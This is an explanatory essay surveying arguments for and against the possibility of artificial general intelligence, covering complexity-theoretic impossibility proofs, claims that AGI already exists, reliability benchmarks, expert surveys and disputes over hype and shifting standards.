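Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system people build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, or even like one whole capacity of it, such as language or reasoning. They also argue that engineers can't avoid the problem by building one capacity at a time, because putting the pieces together wouldn't be feasible in the time available. They don't claim that AGI is impossible in principle, but they quote Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. They call existing systems "decoys" and say that anyone who finds one very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough.

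### Whose behaviour the proof is about

Guerzhoy identifies a gap in this proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). His reply appeared in 2026 in the journal that had published the theorem. Dr Ingenia's problem starts with data about human behaviour, but in the reduction the data come from an arbitrary box. The proof therefore assumes that her method works on every possible box, although she only needs it to work on people.

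Suppose there are two machines, each with a row of 100 switches and a lamp. The first, a counting machine, turns its lamp on when more than half the switches are on. The second, a scrambling machine, encrypts the switch settings with a secret key, and the result determines whether its lamp comes on. A simple program with one adjustable number for each switch can learn to predict the counting machine from a few thousand examples. If the cipher is sound, no feasible method will predict the scrambling machine better than a coin toss. So no feasible method can learn every machine of this type, but it doesn't follow that none can learn the counting machine. Guerzhoy's own examples include telling bright images from dark ones, which is easy, and predicting the output of a hash function, which turns any input into digits that look random.

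In his later taxonomy, Guerzhoy writes that the proof does establish that a fast program can sample some functions that systems like language models can't learn. It leaves open whether human behaviour is more like the counting machine or the scrambling machine.

The same reasoning would rule out things machines already do. If the situations are photographs and the behaviours are labels, it implies that nobody can train a program to label photographs even slightly better than by guessing. Guerzhoy makes this point with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network on a thousand of its categories, and the right label was among the network's top five guesses about 85% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

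With human behaviour, the low standard itself shows that something has gone wrong. Suppose the situations are questions typed to a stranger, and the behaviours are replies of 30 characters, using 26 letters and a space. There are

$$27^{30} \approx 9 \times 10^{42}$$

possible replies. Even if a billion billion of them were things a person might say, a random reply would be human-like only about once in 10²⁵ attempts. A program that answers every question with "I am not sure what you mean" does far better than that. It is not intelligent and needs no training, yet it meets the standard that, according to van Rooij and colleagues, every existing AI system fails to meet.

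They could raise the standard, but Guerzhoy points out that a repaired proof would need an exact definition of "human-like", which nobody has. Limiting the theorem to a suitable part of the data doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody would have to define that part.

He also argues that a proof must account for what a particular learning system tends to learn. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 expects 8 next, although infinitely many rules fit those numbers. Computer scientists call such a tendency an inductive bias. A learner whose bias suits the data needs far fewer examples, and neural networks have biases that seem to suit human language to some extent. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small language models on English and on artificial languages that no human community would speak, some of them made by shuffling the words of English sentences. The models learned ordinary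 English more easily.

In a more careful wording, reported by Neerlandistiek (2024), van Rooij presented the theorem as showing that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". But engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a type of network and a way to train it, so this version doesn't rule out what they do.

Van Rooij and some of her colleagues have since repeated their conclusion, and their paper suggests a possible answer to Guerzhoy. They note that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything that a computer can. Human behaviour might then include every function in the proof, even the one that controls the scrambling machine. But a person, like a program, could calculate what the machine will do only after being given the key, because neither could find the key by watching the lamp.

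They also say that however much AI improves, it will be wrong in exponentially many situations. That may be true, but an AI could be wrong in that many situations and still be right almost always. A hundred binary digits can describe about 1.3 × 10³⁰ situations, so a program that failed in 0.1% of them would fail in more than 10²⁷.

Van Rooij and colleagues are mainly worried about cognitive science, and much of that worry doesn't depend on the theorem. A machine could behave like a person but work quite differently inside, just as different methods can sort a pile of exam papers into the same order. Building such a machine wouldn't necessarily explain the human mind, but the machine could still be an AGI, which only has to be able to do the tasks.

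### What evolution could afford

Children learn to behave like humans, which is hard to explain if such learning is intractable by any method. A defender of the theorem can correctly reply that evolution gave children brains with a suitable inductive bias, but evolution then had to arrive at that bias. Guerzhoy uses this to pose a dilemma. Suppose that, if P ≠ NP, no physical process can produce creatures with human-level language in a feasible time. Evolution is a physical process that did produce them, so either P = NP or human language is the result of an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy would rather doubt P ≠ NP than believe in such an accident, and he concludes that critics who take P ≠ NP for granted may be begging the question.

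Some people do accept that evolution produced human intelligence by luck. *Computation complexity of AGI design* argues that there is a significant chance that creating an AGI from scratch is intractable, and that we see evolution's success only because nobody would be here to ask if it had failed. Its author finds the timing of human evolution consistent with this if human intelligence combines two modules, one of which was easy for evolution to find. The same possibility of luck weakened Chalmers's argument from evolution, and nothing we know about the past rules it out.

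Guerzhoy's dilemma also leaves out a third possibility. "Intractable" describes how the work grows as a problem gets bigger. It doesn't say how much work one particular case takes, and evolution could afford an enormous amount. In 1998 William Whitman and colleagues estimated that about 1.7 × 10³⁰ new bacteria and similar cells form each year. If that has been true for four billion years, the total is

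$$1.7 \times 10^{30} \times 4 \times 10^{9} \approx 7 \times 10^{39} \approx 2^{132}.$$

If each cell tried one setting, evolution could have opened a lock with about 130 switches by trial and error. The supercomputer El Capitan performs only about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. A search could therefore be feasible for evolution over billions of years but infeasible for engineers, even if P ≠ NP and evolution did not depend on an exponentially unlikely accident.

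This helps the critics less than one might expect. The human genome holds about 6.2 billion binary digits, and trial and error could have settled only about 132 of them at once. Evolution must have reached nearly all the rest through small changes that were useful, or at least harmless, at the time, and a search is much easier when it can keep partial successes. For the critics to be right, human intelligence would have to depend on at least one step with no useful or harmless intermediate stages. If that step could occur only in animals with brains, there were far fewer than 2¹³² tries at it.

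*10 quick takes about AGI* uses evolution to argue the opposite. Since evolution found the algorithms needed for abstract reasoning, finding them can't be harder than evolution's search was. Its author adds that engineers have already found weak versions of them by training networks to predict text, without using a planet's worth of resources. That is better evidence than evolution's success, which we were bound to observe because we wouldn't exist without it. People would still exist if the training runs had failed. But the networks learned from text that people had written, so they relied on some of the results of evolution's search. Their success doesn't show that it would be feasible to produce intelligence without human examples. This hardly matters for building an AGI, because the examples exist.

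### Five kinds of doubt

Van Rooij's theorem is one of many arguments that language models have built-in limits. Guerzhoy sorts these arguments by what they would have to prove about human-level language.

| What the argument claims | Example |
|---|---|
| No ordinary computer can produce it | Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine cannot originate anything |
| A computer could produce it, but not in a feasible time | Fodor's worry that anything a person knows may be relevant to anything else |
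| A program could produce it in a feasible time, but models can't learn to do so from a feasible amount of data | Van Rooij's theorem |
| Language models lack the capacity to represent what it takes | The description of language models as "stochastic parrots" |
| Producing it is not a matter of computation at all | The claim by Noam Chomsky and colleagues that true intelligence is capable of moral thinking |

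Guerzhoy admits that some of these classifications are debatable. Chomsky and his colleagues might have meant that a model could never produce text that *looks* like moral thinking. That would be a mathematical claim without a proof, so Guerzhoy prefers to read them as saying that a machine's output would not be moral thinking, whatever it looked like.

His most useful finding is that surprisingly many of the arguments are about learning. The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which describes language models as stitching together sequences of words without regard to meaning. Guerzhoy takes this as a comparison with n-gram models, which predict the next word by counting which words have followed the previous few. Such models do lack capacity. One that uses only the previous five digits can't add two ten-digit numbers, because it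 never has the whole of either number as input. But a large enough neural network can represent a very wide range of functions, including addition, so the question is whether training will find the right one.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that human-level intelligence requires a world model, meaning an internal representation that can predict what will happen, and that language models don't have one. A large network could contain a world model, so his argument also depends on what a network can learn from text.

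Chomsky and his colleagues contrast ChatGPT with a child, who picks up a language from very little data. By about thirteen, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a large model trains on about 10¹³, or 100,000 times as many. This is good evidence that present networks learn less efficiently than children, but it doesn't show that they can't learn what children learn, because engineers can supply the extra text.

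Guerzhoy doesn't think any of the arguments that can be stated precisely is close to a proof. Usually the obstacle is that cognitive scientists can't yet say exactly what people do, or that a result about the worst cases doesn't apply to typical ones. He expects the same difficulty in proving that a system with human-level language is possible, so if anyone builds one, it will probably be before anyone can prove that.

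### The infinite choice barrier

In a series of papers published in 2025, Max Schlereth makes a much stronger claim, that AGI is impossible however much data or computing power anyone has. In *The Infinite Choice Barrier*, Schlereth (2025) considers a program that answers every problem in some infinite range. The main theorem is that, for any margin of error, the program's answer to some problem falls short of the best answer by at least that much.

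Schlereth bases this on Rice's theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that if some programs produce results of a certain kind and others don't, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it does. For example, no program can reliably identify which programs always print the number 7, even though a program that always prints 7 is easy to write. So even if nobody can check in general whether a program is close to the best on every problem, it doesn't follow that no such program exists.

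Even if the theorem were true, it would have little bearing on AGI, because people also fail badly at some problems. Readers raised this objection in the forum thread *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*, started by ICBTheory. One asked how the brain handles such problems, and another pointed out that AGI has never required the best solution to every problem. Schlereth answers that people often decide where an algorithm would keep computing, though they may decide wrongly. But if wrong decisions are allowed, a machine can make them too. A third reader suggested that a program can keep track of its remaining resources and give a random answer when they run out.

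The third paper in the series relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A string that repeats "01" five hundred times has a very short program. A record of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself, so nobody can learn a rule that predicts the tosses. ICBTheory claims that many real problems, particularly those involving social meaning, are incompressible in this way and that no finite algorithm can learn them. But people learn to handle many social problems. Someone can guess better than chance how a friend will take bad news only because the friend's behavior has regularities, and regularities make data compressible.

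### Is training the wrong process?

The theorem by van Rooij and colleagues is the most exact version yet of the claim that computers can't become intelligent because engineers are doing the wrong sort of work on them. It doesn't establish this, but there is another way to assess their conclusion. If the computing needed to train a model doubled with every extra hour of work the model could handle, a tenfold increase in computing would always add a little over three hours. The computing used in training, and the efficiency with which developers use it, have each grown by a roughly constant factor per year. On that assumption, the length of task that models can complete should have grown by about the same number of hours each year.

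METR's time horizons, by contrast, have been doubling every few months. They come mostly from tidy software tasks, and a task's length in hours is not the theorem's *n*, so they can't show how the resources needed to learn human behaviour in general grow. But van Rooij and colleagues expected attempts to scale up to realistic complexity to require astronomical resources, and that hasn't happened for these tasks.

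Training may still be the wrong process for some abilities. A model can't learn a skill from text if nobody has described it, and a model that only imitates people may have trouble going beyond them. In such cases engineers can record different data or let the machine practise and learn from the results, as AlphaZero did with chess, and both methods are still machine learning. To show that machine learning can't lead to AGI, a critic would have to identify something that people learn to do and prove that it is as hard to learn as a cipher, even for a machine that can practise, ask questions and read what people have written about it.

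## 2025 and 2026: whether general intelligence is well defined, and whether it has arrived

Van Rooij and her colleagues treated human-level intelligence as a definite target and argued that nobody can reach it by training. Other critics think "general intelligence" doesn't refer to anything, in which case nobody can build an artificial version of it, just as nobody can build a machine that prints the largest number. Some researchers hold that general intelligence is real and that people have already built it.

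Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik as saying that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural". She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that some of these interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly.

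*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) also denies that human intelligence is general. It argues that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and that people don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he plays badly by the standards of chess software. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that with enough time, memory and data, a brain could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that nobody has unlimited time or memory, so people only handle a tiny fraction of possible problems.

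They are probably right that humans can do only a sliver of all possible tasks, but that sliver includes medicine, law and plumbing, and an AGI only has to match it. Goldfeder and colleagues object to the word "general", but they don't think such a machine is impossible. They want researchers to aim for something harder than AGI, a system that can learn to *exceed* humans at anything important that humans do.

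### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s. Roughly, no learning method does better than any other on average across all possible problems.

Suppose a lamp is either on or off on each of three days. Two programs see the first two days and predict the third. The copying program predicts the lamp will stay as it was on day 2, and the switching program predicts it will change.

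| Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Copying program | Switching program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On | Right | Wrong |
| On | On | Off | Wrong | Right |
| On | Off | On | Wrong | Right |
| On | Off | Off | Right | Wrong |
| Off | On | On | Right | Wrong |
| Off | On | Off | Wrong | Right |
| Off | Off | On | Wrong | Right |
| Off | Off | Off | Right | Wrong |

Each program is right in four of the eight cases. Any other program would also average four, because whatever happens on the first two days, the table has one case where the lamp is on next and one where it is off.

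This result depends on giving all eight cases equal weight. If the lamp stays as it was 90% of the time, the copying program is right 90% of the time and the switching program 10%. Equal weight becomes less realistic as the record gets longer, because almost all possible long records are as patternless as coin tosses. So the theorems mostly describe worlds where there is nothing to learn. Lamps, weather and sentences in our world have patterns, and a learner whose assumptions fit those patterns can do well on many problems.

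The theorems also apply to brains. If they showed that no machine could learn the range of things people learn, they would show that people couldn't either.

Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system with finite energy can't spread it over infinitely many tasks, because each task would get practically none. That would follow if the tasks had nothing in common, but a child who learns to read at six later uses the same skill for chemistry, recipes and contracts. Goldfeder and colleagues may well be right that a specialised system usually beats a general one with the same resources. That matters for what companies build, but an AGI has to match people rather than the best specialised software.

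### General relative to what?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "this machine is an AGI" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies a set of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the machine may use. Majumdar then lists nine conditions, including adapting to new tasks, combining skills and judging one's own chances of success. The simplest is breadth:

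$$\Pr_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here τ is a task drawn from the distribution μ, Π is the score of machine *A* with resources *B*, θ is the pass mark, and δ is the share of tasks the machine may fail.

Whether a machine meets this condition depends on μ. A program that drafts excellent contracts but can't read an X-ray passes if every task is a contract and fails if every task is an X-ray. Majumdar's proof that generality is relative uses two tasks in the same way.

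Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can turn an AGI into something that isn't one. The theorem doesn't support this, because it covers only changes larger than δ. Suppose a machine may fail 5% of tasks and actually fails 1%. If tasks that it can't do replace 3% of the mix, its failure rate rises to

$$0.97 \times 1\% + 3\% = 3.97\%,$$

and it still passes. If they replace 5%, the rate is 5.95% and it fails. No change smaller than 4% could make it fail.

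Another of Majumdar's results is that no program can correctly certify, for every machine, whether that machine is an AGI. Like Rice's theorem, this limits what programs can check but doesn't limit what people can build. People can still estimate how often a machine succeeds by testing it on a random sample of tasks.

Whether a system counts as generally intelligent does depend on the choice of tasks and resources, but this doesn't make AGI impossible. Similarly, a watch is waterproof only down to some depth and for some length of time, yet waterproof watches exist. If we specify the intellectual work that people do and the time and teaching they get, "AGI is possible" becomes a reasonably definite claim, and nothing in Majumdar's paper shows that it is false. Majumdar objects that humans vary too much to serve as a standard. This variation will create borderline cases, but a machine that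 could learn any profession would not be one of them.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that the choice of tasks used to judge general intelligence always reflects values. They call intelligence a thick concept, meaning that calling behaviour intelligent both describes it and expresses approval of it. OpenAI's definition counts economically valuable work, which implies that other work matters less. The entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed testing whether a machine could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, suggested sending a machine into an unfamiliar house to make coffee, while a widely used framework from Google DeepMind leaves out physical tasks. In 2024 the news site The Information reported that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits.

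By such standards, the same machine could count as an AGI under one document's definition and not under another's. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give health as another example of a thick concept. Doctors disagree about what counts as healthy, and values affect where they draw the line, but nobody concludes that health is impossible.

### Tasks and wishes

The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu called AGI impossible in a 2025 essay for The Hinternet. He took AGI to mean a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and looked for tasks that no outsider could perform. He suggested that some village may speak a variety of Karakalpak that nobody has recorded, that a couple may use a private version of their language only in their bedroom, and that a healer in Madagascar may prepare potions in complete secrecy.

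Critics replied that an AGI only has to be able to *learn* such things. Smith-Ruiu accepted this. Neither a machine nor a human linguist can learn the couple's language without entering the bedroom. Machines have begun to learn obscure languages. In 2024 Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar, a word list and about 400 translated sentences of Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated into Kalamang almost as well as a person who had studied the same material, but it was worse than that person at translating from Kalamang.

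Smith-Ruiu makes a different argument in his reply to critics, also in The Hinternet. He says people don't really wish to perform intellectual tasks, but to have theorems named after them or to prove an abusive stepfather wrong. He describes a boy who won a world competition for adding four-digit numbers and was full of nerves and joy. He thinks the boy's hormones had at least as much to do with the task as his neurons, and that anyone who talks about a purely intellectual task has already separated it from the people who had their own reasons for doing it.

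This is a fair account of why people do things, but a sum has the same answer whoever adds it up and whatever their reason. If describing a task already separates it from human wishes, a machine without wishes may be able to do it. Smith-Ruiu's point applies better to acts partly defined by their motive. A son who says "bow" instead of "cow" to tease his mother is playing with her, and a machine that made the same sound might not be. Smith-Ruiu admits, though, that he had let the word "intellectual" drop from his definition when he used that example.

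### The claim that AGI is already here

In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in Nature that AGI already exists. Their commentary, *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, concludes that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too. Others had made similar claims. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compared language models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but already general-purpose.

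Chen and colleagues start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They require breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. According to Johnson, who reported on the work for their university, they don't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike design or superintelligence, since no individual human has all of these. They sort the evidence into three levels:

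- At the first level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation.
- At the second, it wins gold medals at academic olympiads and solves doctoral problems in several fields.
- At the third, it makes revolutionary discoveries, which very few humans ever do.

They think the best models had reached the first two by early 2026, and that people credit each other with general intelligence on much less evidence.

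They also answer several common objections. In response to the objection that models have no bodies, they point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech, and that people would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio. They answer the objection that models have no goals of their own by comparing them to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when asked a question. They accept that models invent facts, but note that people have false memories. They also accept that models need far more data than children, but argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

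Philosophers discussed the commentary under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and many were unconvinced. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but dismiss demands for bodily skills as biased towards humans. Will Conner objected that the example of the alien on the radio shows only that the alien would be intelligent, not that it would be *generally* intelligent. He thought general intelligence might require forming new goals in new situations, and that an oracle doesn't do this. Kenny Easwaran pointed out that Turing had an exact notion of universality for computing but not for intelligence. This also weakens the comparison with ENIAC, because engineers could show that ENIAC was general-purpose by examining its design, but no one can yet do that for a language model.

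Tim Maudlin argued that behaviour isn't enough to establish intelligence, because a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. The table would have to be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin replied that its size doesn't matter because the example is about what intelligence means. He added that shoppers can usually tell at a glance whether something in a grocery store was grown, but a glance would no longer be enough if they knew that many people had been working hard on imitation fruit. In the same way, knowing that engineers built a machine to produce humanlike text should change what people infer from the text.

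Maudlin's point is good if the dispute is about whether machines are intelligent in the way people are. It doesn't count against AGI defined as a set of capabilities, because an imitation melon that tasted, nourished and produced seeds like a real one would do everything the buyer wanted. But it does lead to a more serious doubt about capability, because passing a hard exam may not be good evidence that a machine has many other abilities, as it is for a person.

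Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, develops this doubt in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. She notes that exams for humans assume that nobody taking them has memorised large parts of the internet. One of her examples is a school problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is

$$44 + 58 + 88 = 190,$$

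and the size of the kiwis makes no difference. Researchers at Apple found that adding irrelevant remarks like this made every model they tested do substantially worse. A person who could solve the original would rarely subtract the five small ones. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell recommends testing machines with the methods that psychologists use for babies and animals. Psychologists learned to be careful partly from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 Oskar Pfungst showed that it was reacting to small movements of the questioner, and it failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

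The answer about the chess master is also too quick, because the speed of learning can decide whether someone ever acquires a skill, even if it doesn't matter once they have it. If only forty pages exist about a firm's accounting rules, a learner that needs forty million will never learn them. The Kalamang test suggests that models can sometimes learn from little material, after their enormous general training. The dispute should be about whether they can do so across the whole range of human work, and Chen and colleagues' exam results are only indirect evidence of that.

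### Easy questions

In November, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Most benchmarks are instead designed to find the hardest problems a model can solve. The 544 questions come in families of four close variants.

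The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Given several tries, they also got at least one correct answer for every family, so they seemed to have the necessary ability. But when the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and variants, the five averaged only 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Part of that drop is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four questions in a row right only

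$$0.97^4 \approx 88.5\%$$

of the time. The same arithmetic explains why reliability matters for longer work. With fifty steps and no chance to correct a mistake, the figure falls to about 22%. Models and people can both do much better than that if they check their work, but a model can only correct the mistakes it notices.

The test is deliberately hard for machines. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries and the failure looked absurd, so the scores don't show how often models fail at ordinary easy questions. People would also do badly on a similar collection of optical illusions. Some of the failures are also quite narrow. 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where giving models more time to reason helped much less than it did with text.

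Even so, the results count against the claim that models already have the full range of human abilities. Someone who counts mugs correctly on Monday can normally do it again on Tuesday, and most jobs depend on this consistency. But the results don't support the claim that machines can never be reliable. The gap between a model's best performance and its consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models, and Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress within six months.

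By the capability definition, AGI had probably not arrived by December 2026, though it was no longer absurd to think it had. People may never all agree that it has. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses Susan Schneider's objection to the idea that AI moves in a straight line from narrow to human-level to superhuman. A "savant" system can be far ahead of people at some things and far behind at others, so it might prove theorems that no human could and still miscount mugs.

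### Who believes what

People who survey AI researchers rarely ask whether AGI is impossible, and readers often treat answers to other questions as answers to that one. The table covers four surveys: one at AI@50, a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary; one by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, run in 2012 and 2013; one by Katja Grace and colleagues, run in 2023; and one by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in 2025.

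| Survey | Respondents | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50 | 123 | The earliest that machines will simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 41% "never", 41% in more than 50 years |
| Müller and Bostrom | 170 | The year by which there is a 50% chance of a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 4% "never" |
| Müller and Bostrom | 170 | The same, for a 90% chance | 16.5% "never" |
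| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | When unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | When machines will be able to take over every *occupation* in this way | 50% chance by 2116 |
| AAAI | 475 | Whether scaling up current AI approaches will yield AGI | 76% "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |

The highest figure for "never" is the 41% at AI@50, but the question there was about "every other aspect of human intelligence", which could include consciousness, and the conference was small. When Müller and Bostrom asked about professions instead, very few people said never. Those who did were denying only that the chance would ever reach 50% or 90%, which is a weaker claim than that AGI is impossible.

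The question behind the AAAI figure was only about scaling up current approaches, though people sometimes cite the figure as if three quarters of experts thought AGI was impossible. Someone who expects a new method to produce AGI in ten years would also have answered "unlikely". Deutsch would presumably have given that answer too.

The forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, yet the two questions from Grace and colleagues produced dates 69 years apart. These dates are therefore a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, and the surveyed researchers gave them before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

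Surveys of philosophers have mostly asked about minds instead of capabilities. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 67% answered that Searle's Chinese Room doesn't understand Chinese, and 18% that it does. About 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, compared with 3% for the systems of the time. A philosopher could doubt that machines can understand or be conscious and still expect AGI.

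Forecasts of AGI from late 2026 range from before 2028 to never. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" by then at over 50%. The researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation. All three treat AGI as possible but disagree about the date. Landgrebe and Smith, who published a renewed case against AGI in October, still expect it never to come.

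### Hype and goalposts

Each side suspects the other's motives. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports that many researchers see company leaders' predictions of AGI as marketing spin. Gopnik called AGI "a very good marketing slogan". Smith-Ruiu suspects that defining intelligence as the ability to do office tasks suits the tech industry, because that definition counts spreadsheet work but excludes the skills of a Malagasy healer.

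These suspicions are reasonable, since companies that say AGI is close can attract investors and staff. But a drug company also profits from saying that its drug works, and people find out whether it does from trials. Commercial interests can also lead companies to set a stricter standard for AGI. Chen and colleagues complain that the industry sets the bar too high, by demanding the perfect reliability that customers would pay for.

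Belkin thinks people resist the idea of AGI because it threatens their sense of being uniquely intelligent, as Copernicus and Darwin did. Chen and colleagues accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. They write that hypotheses which "retreat before each new success" are dogma, not science. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* makes the same charge against them, arguing that claims to have achieved AGI depend on redefining the term's historical meaning.

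The standard for AGI has become easier to meet in some ways and harder in others. In 1970 Minsky expected a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped physical work when it became clear that robots would go on struggling with objects. That change lowered the standard, but sceptics raised it when they stopped counting chess as a sign of intelligence after Deep Blue's victory.

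Dropping a test after a machine passes it is sometimes reasonable. Chess seemed a good test because people who play it well can usually do many other difficult things. Deep Blue could do nothing else, so its victory showed that a machine could pass the test without general ability, and it was sensible to look for a better one. Critics are harder to excuse if they replace each test only after a machine has passed it and never name one they would accept.

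Someone who thinks AGI is impossible in principle believes there is at least one intellectual task humans can do that no machine will ever do. If they name that task now, their motives won't matter, because anyone can check whether a machine has done it.
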